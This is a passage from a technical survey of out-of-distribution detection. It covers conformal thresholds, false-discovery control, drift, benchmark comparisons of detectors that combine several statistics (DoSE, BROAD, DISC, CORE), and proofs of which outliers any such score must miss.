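The designer must set the threshold on examples that were not used to fit the combiner. Reusing the same examples causes the clearest problem in a nearest-neighbour detector, where each fitting example is at distance zero from itself. A threshold set on those examples is therefore zero, and the detector flags practically every new input. Other combiners have a milder form of this problem.

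A safe procedure splits the normal data into separate parts for training the model, fitting the combiner and setting the threshold. If the combiner uses p-values, the examples that define them belong to the fitting part. Any choice that depends on the data, such as which statistics to keep, should also be made before setting the threshold. DoSE uses the same held-out set to check for memorisation and to set the threshold, so adjusting the training until the check looks good could make the threshold slightly too optimistic.

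Choosing a score after seeing the p-values can double the false-alarm rate. Suppose one candidate score treats high values of a statistic as suspicious and another treats low values as suspicious. If the target rate is 5% and the designer uses whichever score gives the smaller p-value for each input, the detector flags 5% of normal inputs at each end, or 10% in total. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives a counterexample with three reference examples and two new inputs, in which using p-values to choose between two scores breaks the error guarantee. The paper avoids this problem by using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 on normal inputs.

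Some methods learn the score from the threshold data or the new inputs. This is valid if the learning treats held-out examples and new normal inputs alike, so that their scores remain exchangeable. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) calls this the key principle. These methods can need less data, but the designer may have to refit the detector for each new batch.

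### When each statistic has its own p-value

Setting a valid threshold for each statistic doesn't guarantee a valid threshold for the combination. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets separate 5% thresholds for an isolation forest, the local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour detector. Its strictest filter accepts an input only if all three detectors accept it. The paper notes that the separate thresholds don't guarantee a joint false-alarm rate. The filter could reject from 5% of normal inputs, if all three detectors reject the same ones, to 15%, if each rejects different ones.

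One solution is to use a combining rule that is valid under any dependence. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), which detects unfamiliar inputs to specialised language models, uses rules by Vovk and Wang that multiply an average of the p-values by a constant. The constant is 2 for the ordinary mean, e for the geometric mean, and the number of p-values for the minimum. For p-values of 0.02 and 0.40, these three rules give 0.42, 0.24 and 0.04. Because the rules must hold under the worst possible dependence, they are often stricter than necessary. For example, if two p-values are always identical, doubling their mean halves the false-alarm rate.

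Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a guarantee for any dependence that also covers the luck of the held-out set. They compute K conformal p-values for one input, sort them from smallest to largest, and flag the input if, for any i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ α i / (C K), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for any dependence among the statistics, and ε allows for an unlucky held-out set. If that set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ε makes the test more sensitive but requires more held-out examples.

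In the ResNet experiments, K was 11. With α = 10% and ε = 1, C is 6.04, so the rule flags an input if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0015, or if all 11 are at most 0.017, with intermediate limits for the numbers of p-values in between. A Bonferroni rule with the same allowance for the held-out set would compare only the smallest p-value with a limit, which would be 0.0045, three times as high. It would also be valid under any dependence between the statistics. The more complicated rule therefore helps only when several statistics are unusual together.

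With α and δ both at 10% and ε = 1, the guarantee also requires about 2,500 held-out examples for five statistics and about 10,600 for 11. This requirement is conservative, and in their tests with 5,000 examples the measured false-alarm rates stayed below the limit, though they were close to it on SVHN with the ResNet. However, the 5,000 examples came from the training sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If the pre-trained networks had already seen them, the examples were not exchangeable with new inputs, so the proof wouldn't apply.

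A simpler solution is to treat the result of any combining rule as a new score and compute its conformal p-value on a fresh held-out set. This needs no correction for dependence.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are right.

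The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common outliers are, even if the detector stays the same.

| Share of outliers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

For this reason, a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that an input has a 95% chance of being an outlier. A benchmark with equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers can also be very misleading about how a detector would perform in use.

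The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are wrong, counting the share as zero if there are no flags. In the example with 1% outliers, reducing the FDR to about 10% while still detecting 80 outliers would require a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. The designer rarely knows the share of outliers, and so usually can't calculate this rate in advance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses the cut-off from the batch itself. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which

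p₍ₖ₎ ≤ α k / m,

and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here α is the target FDR. Suppose ten inputs include four with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.021 and 0.035, and the rest are above 0.1. With a target of 10%, the limits for the first four places are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags all four inputs. If the other three had been ordinary, the input with 0.035 would have had the smallest p-value, which is above the limit of 0.01, and it would have passed. Whether the procedure flags an input therefore depends on the rest of the batch.

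Conformal p-values of different inputs are dependent because they all use the same held-out set. If the lowest scores in that set happen to be unusually high, every new input looks a little more suspicious. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR despite this dependence. Their proof covers p-values of different inputs, each with one combined score, but not several statistics of the same input, so Magesh and colleagues needed the extra correction in C.

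Other methods are less robust to a shared held-out set. Bates and colleagues considered using Fisher's method to test whether a whole batch is free of outliers. The p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but these correlations add up over a large batch. If the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

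### False discovery control in practice

Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values from their combination of typicality and the score statistic. With FashionMNIST as the normal data, the procedure flagged few normal images and missed few MNIST digits at low values of α. But at least half of the images in the mixture were outliers, which makes a low false discovery rate (FDR) much easier to achieve. They also plotted the false-alarm rate rather than the FDR.

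With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the procedure was useful only for α above 0.2. Below that, all five images it flagged were normal, even though the false-alarm rate was only 0.07% (five of about 7,000 normal test images).

A likely cause is that their formula gives a p-value of zero to any image more extreme than all 3,000 held-out images on either statistic, so the procedure flags it at any level. If the two statistics are independent, about 4.7 of the 7,000 normal images should be this extreme, which is close to the five observed. Adding 1 to both counts in the formula would have kept these images' p-values too large for the procedure to flag them on this evidence alone.

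The added 1 also limits detection, because with n held-out examples no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) work out the consequences in *Beyond Validity* for 1,000 held-out examples, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target FDR of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001, so the procedure has to flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains ten outliers and the detector separates them perfectly, it finds them all. If the batch contains five, even a perfect detector finds just 3.1% of them on average, because five normal inputs would also have to look very unusual by chance before the procedure could flag anything. The score is already perfect in this case, so the solution is to use more held-out examples.

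The AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at such strict cut-offs. Suppose one detector gives normal inputs and outliers Gaussian scores whose means are 2.33 standard deviations apart. Another detector separates 90% of outliers perfectly and scores the rest like normal inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% the Gaussian detector finds 22% of outliers and the other finds 90%. In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach likewise found that detectors with equal AUROCs could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of outliers they detected.

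Controlling the FDR limits the share of flags that are wrong only on average, so the share in a single batch can be much larger. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous upper bounds on the actual share. These bounds also apply to scores learned from the data, provided the scores of normal inputs remain exchangeable.

### When normal data drift

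All these guarantees fail if new normal inputs no longer resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the combined score of normal inputs is Gaussian and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a new camera lowers all the scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 13%. If it raises them by the same amount, the rate falls to 1.6%, but the detector may also miss more outliers.

A sum of log densities can be especially sensitive to drift in a single statistic because the KDE's tails are steep. If drift pushes 10% of normal inputs just outside the training range on one statistic, the detector could flag nearly all of that 10%, even though their other statistics haven't changed.

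If only the mix of normal inputs has changed, the designer can reweight the held-out examples. A hospital might now see more elderly patients, for instance, while the scans of patients of any given age look the same as before. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = ( w(x) + Σᵢ w(zᵢ) 1[S(zᵢ) ≤ S(x)] ) / ( w(x) + Σᵢ w(zᵢ) ),

where zᵢ are the held-out examples, the bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and w is how many times more common such inputs are now than before. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

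Reweighting makes strong evidence harder to get for inputs that used to be rare. If w(x) is 10 and the weights of 999 held-out examples average 1, the p-value can't fall below 10/1,009, or about 0.01. The weights also have to be estimated. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that weighted p-values may lack the kind of dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires, in which case controlling the FDR takes a different procedure.

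No weighting can help with normal inputs unlike any in the held-out set, such as images from a new type of scanner. The designer also can't tell from normal data alone whether such a change is harmless. They have to decide whether these images now count as normal and, if so, collect new examples and set the threshold again.

To check for drift, someone can examine a sample of recent inputs, including ones the detector accepted, and count how many of the normal ones it flagged. If the threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 999 held-out examples, the detector should flag about 50 of 1,000 recent normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 10. Half the variance comes from the recent sample and half from the held-out examples used to set the threshold. A count of 55 would be unremarkable, but 75 would be good evidence that the false-alarm rate had risen.

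## Does a combined score detect more than the best single statistic?

If the outliers are varied, a combined score usually detects more of them than any single statistic. A single statistic often does better on a particular kind of outlier, but a designer can't know which statistic without examples of that kind.

Suppose a detector has five independent Gaussian statistics, and each of five kinds of outlier shifts a different one by 3 standard deviations in the suspicious direction. Each statistic has an AUROC of 0.983 on the kind of outlier that shifts it and 0.5 on the other four, for an average of 0.597. The sum of all five has an AUROC of 0.829 on every kind, which is lower than that of the best statistic for each kind but much higher than any single statistic's average.

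### DoSE's benchmark

Morningstar and colleagues compared DoSE with four detectors based on the likelihood. The first two were the plain likelihood and the typicality test. The third, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), averages the log-likelihood over five separately trained models and subtracts its variance, so an input scores worse if its log-likelihood varies widely across the models. The fourth, the likelihood ratio, tries to cancel the influence of the background by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model trained on images with randomly altered pixels.

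In their 2021 paper on DoSE, Morningstar and colleagues trained five models on each of five datasets and tested 36 pairs of normal data and outliers. Every method used the same trained models, except that the likelihood ratio also needed an extra one, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each version of DoSE had an average rank of 1.2 when compared with the four competing methods. The plain likelihood averaged 2.2, typicality 2.7, WAIC 3.1 and the likelihood ratio 4.2. The paper described DoSE's performance as state of the art among unsupervised detectors.

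The average rank hides large differences between pairs, as these AUROCs show.

| Normal data → outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, KDE | DoSE, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
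| CIFAR-10 → mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| MNIST → mirrored MNIST | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |

DoSE's gains were largest where the likelihood failed badly. On CIFAR-100, DoSE was only slightly better than chance. On mirrored digits, the additional statistics made both versions of DoSE worse than the likelihood alone.

Each of the five runs of the KDE version beat all five runs of every rival on the pairs that earlier work had found hard. If two methods were equally good and their runs independent, all five runs of the first would beat all five runs of the second about once in 250 times. So the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run, though it could still depend on the choice of datasets.

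DoSE was also less sensitive than the other methods to the design of the model. When Morningstar and colleagues used a VAE with more than two latent dimensions, DoSE's results stayed similar, but those of the other methods became substantially worse.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. First, ten of the 36 sets of outliers were random noise, on which the plain likelihood already scored at least 0.997. Second, the comparison may understate how well the likelihood ratio can work. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was within 0.001 of the plain likelihood's on all eight sets of outliers, so subtracting the second model's likelihood changed almost nothing. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the ratio might work better with a different kind of generative model.

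The third reason matters most here. The benchmark has no detector that fits a density to a single DoSE statistic other than the likelihood, such as the VAE's rate or Glow's Jacobian term. For FashionMNIST, the rate was much more informative than the likelihood, and a KDE of the rate alone might have come close to 0.998. The benchmark shows that DoSE beat detectors based on the likelihood, but it doesn't establish whether DoSE beat its own best single statistic.

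Bergamin and colleagues did compare their combined score with each of its two statistics, and it beat the better one for some models but not others. Later results also weaken the case from CelebA. With the continuous flow that Bomatter and colleagues used in 2026, the plain likelihood did slightly better on that pair than the method that adds its separate terms.

### Five kinds of unusual image

BROAD, the benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, is a better test because it compares a combination with many single detectors on five kinds of outlier. The outliers include photographs of new classes from three collections, synthetic images from two generators (BigGAN and Stable Diffusion), adversarial attacks on either the tested classifier or a different one, and images corrupted by strong blur, noise, snow or brightness changes.

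For each classifier, Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the eight detection scores they had chosen without using outliers. They used only correctly classified images from a held-out set of 45,000, because misclassified images can have unusual scores even though they are in-distribution.

They chose the number of Gaussians by how well the mixture detected the classifier's own mistakes, but the choice made little difference. In these tuning experiments, the average AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.829 with one Gaussian and 0.837 with ten. On the ResNet-50, it was 0.719 with one and 0.735 with ten. Most of the benefit on the transformer therefore came from combining the scores rather than from the more flexible density.

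The next two tables compare the mixture with 17 single detectors. The "Best for this kind" column gives the highest AUROC of any single detector on that row, so the detector can change from row to row. The column's average is the average AUROC a designer would get by knowing the kind of outlier in advance and picking the best single detector for it.

| Vision transformer | Best for this kind | Best single detector on average | Mixture |
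|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.856 | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| Synthetic images | 0.778 | 0.690 | 0.785 |
| Corruptions | 0.956 | 0.833 | 0.928 |
| Several classes | 0.725 | 0.634 | 0.733 |
| Average | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.844 |

| ResNet-50 | Best for this kind | Best single detector on average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.804 |
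| Adversarial attacks | 0.715 | 0.684 | 0.752 |
| Synthetic images | 0.656 | 0.639 | 0.624 |
| Corruptions | 0.914 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| Several classes | 0.675 | 0.609 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.739 |

The mixture had the best average with both the transformer and the ResNet, though it ranked first on only two of the five kinds with the transformer and one with the ResNet. Choosing the best method for each kind would have raised the average by only about 0.015 with either model.

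The gain was much larger on the transformer, at 6.86 percentage points. For the ResNet, the paper reports a gain of 4.04 points, but its table shows 1.94. The 4.04 figure is the lead over ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations. The best single detector on average was SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

Even the best single detector on average can only be identified after testing on outliers. For the transformer, it was the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer, which was third worst of the 17 on the ResNet. A designer without outliers might do no better than choosing a mid-ranked detector. The median detector averaged 0.738 on the transformer and 0.683 on the ResNet, and the mixture scored 10.6 and 5.6 points higher.

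The mixture could also detect outliers when one of its statistics was badly misleading for them. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers was the best single detector of corruptions and attacks, but its AUROC was only 0.261 on images with several classes, which usually had smaller distances than normal images. The mixture included this distance and still had an AUROC of 0.733 on them. This may be partly because a density can be low for unusually small distances as well as large ones, although other scores in the mixture also detected these images fairly well.

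On the ResNet, the mixture's AUROC was 0.770 for Stable Diffusion images but 0.477, slightly worse than chance, for BigGAN images. The classifier got 89% of the BigGAN images right, compared with 74% of real photographs, so scores based on its confidence tended to rate them as especially normal. One of the mixture's eight scores, the length of a gradient, had an AUROC of 0.757 on the same images, but the other seven evidently outweighed it.

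The choice of scores mattered too. With the eight scores chosen for the transformer, the ResNet mixture averaged 0.719, no better than SHE alone. An appendix table gives a higher result on images with several classes, which would raise that average to 0.734. The transformer mixture averaged 0.839 with the scores chosen for the ResNet, almost as high as with its own set.

### Denoising statistics

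Jaziri and colleagues' detector, DISC, computes several measures of a diffusion model's denoising errors at up to 20 noise levels, then fits an isolation forest to the values for normal images. Jaziri and colleagues compared it with single scores from classifiers, averaging the AUROC over several sets of outliers.

On ImageNet, DISC averaged 0.740. The best single score, at 0.653, was a Mahalanobis distance combined with ODIN, a method that slightly alters the image before scoring it. On CIFAR-10, DISC averaged 0.826, behind the plain Mahalanobis distance at 0.842 and two other single scores. DISC trailed the Mahalanobis distance by about 0.015, somewhat more than the standard deviation of either result over five random seeds (about 0.011). A diffusion detector that used only pixel error scored 0.753 on CIFAR-10, so combining measures improved on the simplest denoising statistic.

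The ImageNet comparison may make DISC look better than it is. Jaziri and colleagues resized the ImageNet pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, whereas a ResNet-50 classifier normally takes images 224 pixels wide. If the classifier also received the small versions, this would help explain why most of its scores averaged close to 0.5.

DISC has a slightly lower ImageNet average, 0.728, in a breakdown over eight sets of outliers. The breakdown also compares DISC with detectors that use one denoising measure at all noise levels.

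| Outliers for ImageNet | Best single score | Its AUROC | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong) | Difference in another network's features | 0.626 | 0.607 |
| Mirrored images | Classifier's energy score | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| ImageNet-O (new classes) | Mahalanobis distance with ODIN | 0.690 | 0.658 |
| Images with a black patch | Texture | 0.898 | 0.767 |
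| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | Difference in another network's features | 0.606 | 0.557 |
| Butterflies | Pixel error | 0.983 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | Texture | 0.956 | 0.801 |
| MNIST | Texture | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Average | | 0.790 | 0.728 |

DISC had the best average of any detector but was not the best on any single set. Its own texture measure had the second-best average, 0.710, when used alone. Adding all the other measures raised the average by only 0.018 and lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 0.956 to 0.801. If mainly the texture values are unusual, many of the isolation forest's random splits will use statistics that don't help.

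If the kind of outlier were known in advance, one could choose the best detector for it. Combining statistics achieved much more of the gain from that choice on BROAD than on ImageNet. On BROAD's transformer, the choice would raise the average from 0.776 to 0.858, and the mixture achieved 83% of that gain. On the ResNet, it achieved 54%. On ImageNet, the choice would raise the average from 0.710 to 0.790, and DISC achieved only about 23% of that gain.

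In the DISC experiments, Jaziri and colleagues put the outputs of all the classifier-based detectors into one list, as BROAD's mixture does, and used it to identify the type of outlier, but they did not report its AUROC for ordinary detection. It is therefore unclear whether DISC's lead on ImageNet came from the denoising statistics or from using many statistics instead of one.

DISC's main purpose was to identify the type of outlier, and reducing its statistics to a single score discards much of the information needed to do that. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small neural network on examples of each type. On ImageNet, it identified the type correctly 62% of the time using DISC's statistics and 34% using classifier-based scores. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%. Knowing the type could help someone decide, after an alarm, whether to repair a sensor or collect new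 training data, but this method requires labelled outliers.

Jaziri and colleagues also tested DISC on tables from ADBench, using its two measures for tabular data.

| Detector | Average AUROC on tables |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model, squared error without an isolation forest | 0.641 |
| Isolation forest on the original columns | 0.763 |
| Isolation forest on squared errors at all noise levels | 0.850 |
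| DISC (squared errors and order of features) | 0.860 |

Most of the improvement over the plain diffusion detector came from giving the isolation forest the separate errors. Adding a second kind of measure contributed only 0.010.

DISC's lead over the older tabular detectors is harder to interpret because DISC trained only on normal rows, while ADBench's unsupervised detectors usually train on data that contain some anomalies. On a yeast dataset, DISC scored 0.997 and all 12 older detectors listed scored below 0.5, a gap large enough to suggest that differences in training data may have contributed. DISC also lost clearly on some datasets, including one of heart measurements, where it scored 0.712 and principal component analysis scored 0.956.

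### Combining scores from one classifier

Two recent methods combine a few carefully chosen scores from one classifier with a fixed formula, instead of fitting a density to many. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* first rescales or clips the classifier's internal activations, because earlier work found that this separates normal images from outliers more clearly. It then combines four signals:

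- a confidence score
- a score based partly on features that the classifier hardly uses
- a score based on the distance to the average features of each class
- a bonus if the nearest class average and the classifier's output indicate the same class

The last signal is unusual because it measures agreement between two ways of classifying the same image. With a vision transformer, the two methods agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but on 43% to 66% of images in four outlier sets. With BiT, a large convolutional network, they agreed on 74% of normal images and 32% to 52% of outliers.

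With BiT and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the ensemble missed 27.57% of outliers on average, about 6 percentage points fewer than the best of 16 existing methods. It came first on three of the four outlier sets. With the transformer, it came first on only one set but generally finished second or third on the rest, which gave it the best average. At least nine methods finished in the top three on some combination of network and outliers, so no single detector was reliably among the best.

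These results probably overstate what a designer without access to outliers could achieve. The decision not to clip activations for the distance-based score drew on a comparison over the same four outlier sets as the main ImageNet test. One setting also had different values for ImageNet and CIFAR.

*CORE* combines only two scores. In a classifier's last layer, each class's weights define a direction in feature space. *CORE* splits an image's features into a part along the predicted class's direction and a perpendicular remainder. The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's output, but it tends to point in a similar direction for normal images of the same class.

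The first score is the energy, log Σ e^(output), which is high when the classifier responds strongly to at least one class. The second is the cosine similarity between the image's remainder and the average remainder for its predicted class. *CORE* subtracts each score's average on training images, divides by its standard deviation and adds the results:

S(x) = (energy − μ₁)/σ₁ + (cosine − μ₂)/σ₂.

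*CORE* tested five combinations of network and normal data, each with eight sets of outliers. The sum had the best average AUROC, at 0.849, and came first in three of the five settings. The best single detector, an improved Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.836, only 0.013 lower, and the energy alone averaged 0.806. Some detectors that did well in one setting failed in another. For example, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.815 with one CIFAR-100 network but 0.448, worse than chance, with a transformer trained on ImageNet.

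An ordinary or high value on one score can offset a low value on the other, so the paper's description of the sum as a logical "or", in which either an unusual energy or an unusual remainder triggers detection, is too strong. Suppose both scores are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.35, in the middle of the range *CORE* reports. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold for the sum is about −2.7. An image with a cosine 3 standard deviations below average is flagged if its energy is average. If its energy is 1 standard deviation above average, the sum is −2 and the image passes, although only about one normal image in 740 has a cosine that low.

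### Computing cost

Combining scores adds little computation when they all come from a calculation the model already performs. Glow has to compute its latent and Jacobian terms to get the likelihood, so DoSE adds only three density lookups. WAIC needs the likelihood from five separate models. *CORE* needs one pass through the classifier and a few operations on its last features, and its ImageNet experiments used only about 13 training images per class to estimate the average directions.

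Inference time rises quickly when a score needs gradients or several passes through the network. Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured it in multiples of one ordinary forward pass, including the pass that classifies the image. They also tested a fast mixture of five scores that all come from a single pass.

| Detector | Transformer: time | Transformer: average AUROC | ResNet-50: time | ResNet-50: average AUROC |
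|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector on average | 1.23 | 0.776 | 1.00 | 0.719 |
| Fast mixture | 1.25 | 0.827 | 1.19 | 0.723 |
| Mixture of eight scores chosen for the network | 11.53 | 0.844 | 10.92 | 0.739 |

The slowest combination, the transformer's set of scores applied to the ResNet, took 13.92 times as long as a forward pass. Three scores accounted for most of that time: one that compares several altered copies of the image (5.15 forward passes), the gradient-based score (3.86) and ODIN (2.94).

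On the transformer, the fast mixture kept about three quarters of the full mixture's gain over the best single detector, with almost no extra computation. On the ResNet, it barely improved on SHE.

DISC has to run its denoising network at 10 to 20 noise levels and compute every measure at each one. Jaziri and colleagues compare this computation with that of other methods that repeat calculations, such as running several separately trained classifiers. They consider it justified when the user also wants to know the type of outlier.

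An average AUROC can understate how much worse the fast mixture does than the full mixture on a particular threat. On one type of adversarial attack designed against the ResNet, the full mixture had an AUROC of 0.892 and the fast mixture 0.669.

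## Which outliers will any such score miss?

A detector can't recognise outliers whose scores have the same distribution as those of normal inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that such outliers exist for practically any statistic. Better training can't solve this problem, because the proof holds even for a detector that uses the exact distribution of normal inputs.

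### The impossibility argument

1. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and φ a statistic. The detector uses only φ(x), and flags x if φ(x) falls in some rejection region R.
2. Assume that, for a non-negligible share of normal inputs, φ(x) doesn't determine x. We can then divide the inputs that share a value of φ into two groups, A and B, both of which occur among normal inputs.
3. Construct a new distribution Q in which each value of φ is as common as under P. Among the inputs that share a value, multiply the probability of group A by some λ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the probabilities again add to 1.
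4. Q differs from P, because group A is rarer. But φ has the same distribution under both.
5. The probability that φ(x) falls in R is therefore the same under P and Q, whatever R is. The detector flags the same share of outliers as of normal inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose that at every value of φ, half of the normal images show a dog facing left and the other half show one facing right. With λ = 1/3, only a quarter of the dogs in the new distribution face left, but no threshold on φ can detect the change.

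Zhang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. They draw a point (x₁, x₂) and flip the sign of x₂ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The resulting points cover only half the plane, but each is as far from the origin as before. The log density depends only on that distance, so both the likelihood and the typicality test have an AUROC of 0.5.

These outliers would be hard for any detector to catch. Points in the occupied half are twice as common under Q as under P, so at a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a detector designed for Q could catch only 10% of them. In 100 dimensions, the likelihood can fail much more seriously for the same reason. If each outlier is a normal draw with every minus sign removed, its norm is unchanged, so the likelihood still has an AUROC of 0.5. But only about one normal draw in 10³⁰ has all 100 coordinates positive,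 so counting positive coordinates would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

### Why a list of statistics still has a blind spot

Jaziri and colleagues extended the proof by constructing two distributions, one that makes group A rarer and one that makes group B rarer. The statistic has the same distribution under both as it does on normal data. A single number therefore can't distinguish these two kinds of outlier from normal data or from each other, which matters when diagnosing what has gone wrong.

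The proof also works when φ(x) is a list of statistics T₁(x), …, T_k(x), although they present the result as a limitation of single numbers and offer such a list as the remedy. Groups A and B then consist of inputs that agree on all k statistics, and the remaining steps are the same. A sum of log densities, a one-class SVM and Fisher's method all fail on the resulting outliers, because they receive the same lists equally often from both distributions.

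The proof would fail if the list identified every input uniquely, but a few statistics can't do that for images. A computer usually stores a number in 64 bits, so five statistics can take at most about 10⁹⁶ combinations of values. Glow's estimate of roughly 7,400 nats for a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to about 10³²⁰⁰ typical photographs. Even if that is a large overestimate, vast numbers of photographs must share the same five values.

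Adding statistics lets the score detect more outliers. In the 100-dimensional example, the sum of the coordinates has a standard deviation of 10 on normal data but averages about 80 once the minus signs are removed, so a score that uses both the sum and the norm detects those outliers. Sorting the coordinates of a normal draw from smallest to largest leaves the norm, the sum, the largest coordinate and the number of positive coordinates unchanged, although only about one draw in 10¹⁵⁸ would be sorted by chance. A statistic that compares neighbouring coordinates would detect the sorted inputs, but the score would still miss other outliers.

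Adding a statistic reduces the set of outlier distributions that the score must miss only if the new statistic varies among inputs with the same values of the existing statistics. Bergamin and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason to combine tests, but acknowledge that the combined test's power also depends on the outliers. In the Gaussian example, their two statistics for a single input depend only on its norm, so they miss every outlier distribution that leaves the norm's distribution unchanged.

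Reducing the list of statistics to one score can hide additional outliers. If two statistics T₁ and T₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the sum of their log densities depends only on T₁² + T₂². Suppose that some outliers have the usual distribution of T₁² + T₂², but their T₂ is always exactly 0. Their combined scores match those of in-distribution inputs, although T₂ alone would distinguish them. A different combining rule could catch these outliers without any new statistics.

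### Which outliers matter?

Many of the outliers in the proof are harmless. For example, few users would want an alarm when slightly more dogs face right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify the relevant outliers before comparing detectors, since any statistic with more power against some outliers has less against others.

The relevant outliers may often be inputs that the normal distribution could never produce. For example, nobody would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, no matter how many they drew. This assumption is plausible, but no finite sample can confirm it. If it holds, a perfect model gives every outlier a density of zero, so the likelihood alone separates outliers perfectly from normal inputs.

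A very small error in the model can reverse this result. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 possible outliers. If the model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the outliers, spread evenly, each outlier gets a probability of 1 in a million and each normal image gets only 0.99 in a million. Every outlier is then more likely under the model than every normal image, although the average log-likelihood of normal images has fallen by only 0.01 nats.

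Zhang and colleagues think that DoSE and the typicality test work by compensating for such errors. If so, these detectors succeed only when the errors show up in the chosen statistics.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can avoid the errors if it is trained with examples of the outliers. They trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and penalised it for giving MNIST digits high likelihoods. The likelihood's AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of unseen clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network could therefore represent a suitable density, but ordinary training on clothing hadn't produced it.

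An adversary who knows the statistics can design an input to look normal on all of them at once. Natural outliers do this only by chance, so results on natural outliers do not carry over to deliberate attacks.

### What has to be assumed about the outliers

Learning theory can make "relevant outliers" precise. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which a learner that gets only normal examples can, with high probability, come close to the lowest possible error, and others under which no learner can. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the conditions behind some of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

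Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that assuming normal inputs and outliers never overlap isn't enough to guarantee accurate detection. Suppose a normal input can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and every outlier is that missing number. No finite sample of normal inputs reveals which number is missing. If a share α of all inputs are outliers, no learner can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. With 1% outliers, that limit is 0.99%, only slightly below the 1% error of a detector that never flags anything.

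Garov and Chaudhuri added further assumptions. For each one, they asked whether a learner can succeed with enough examples, and whether the same number of examples is enough for every case that satisfies the assumption.

| Assumption in addition to no overlap | Can a learner succeed with enough examples? | Is one sample size enough for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates outliers from normal inputs | Yes | If normal inputs lie within a known diameter |
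| The density of normal inputs, or of outliers, changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | If normal inputs lie within a known diameter |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

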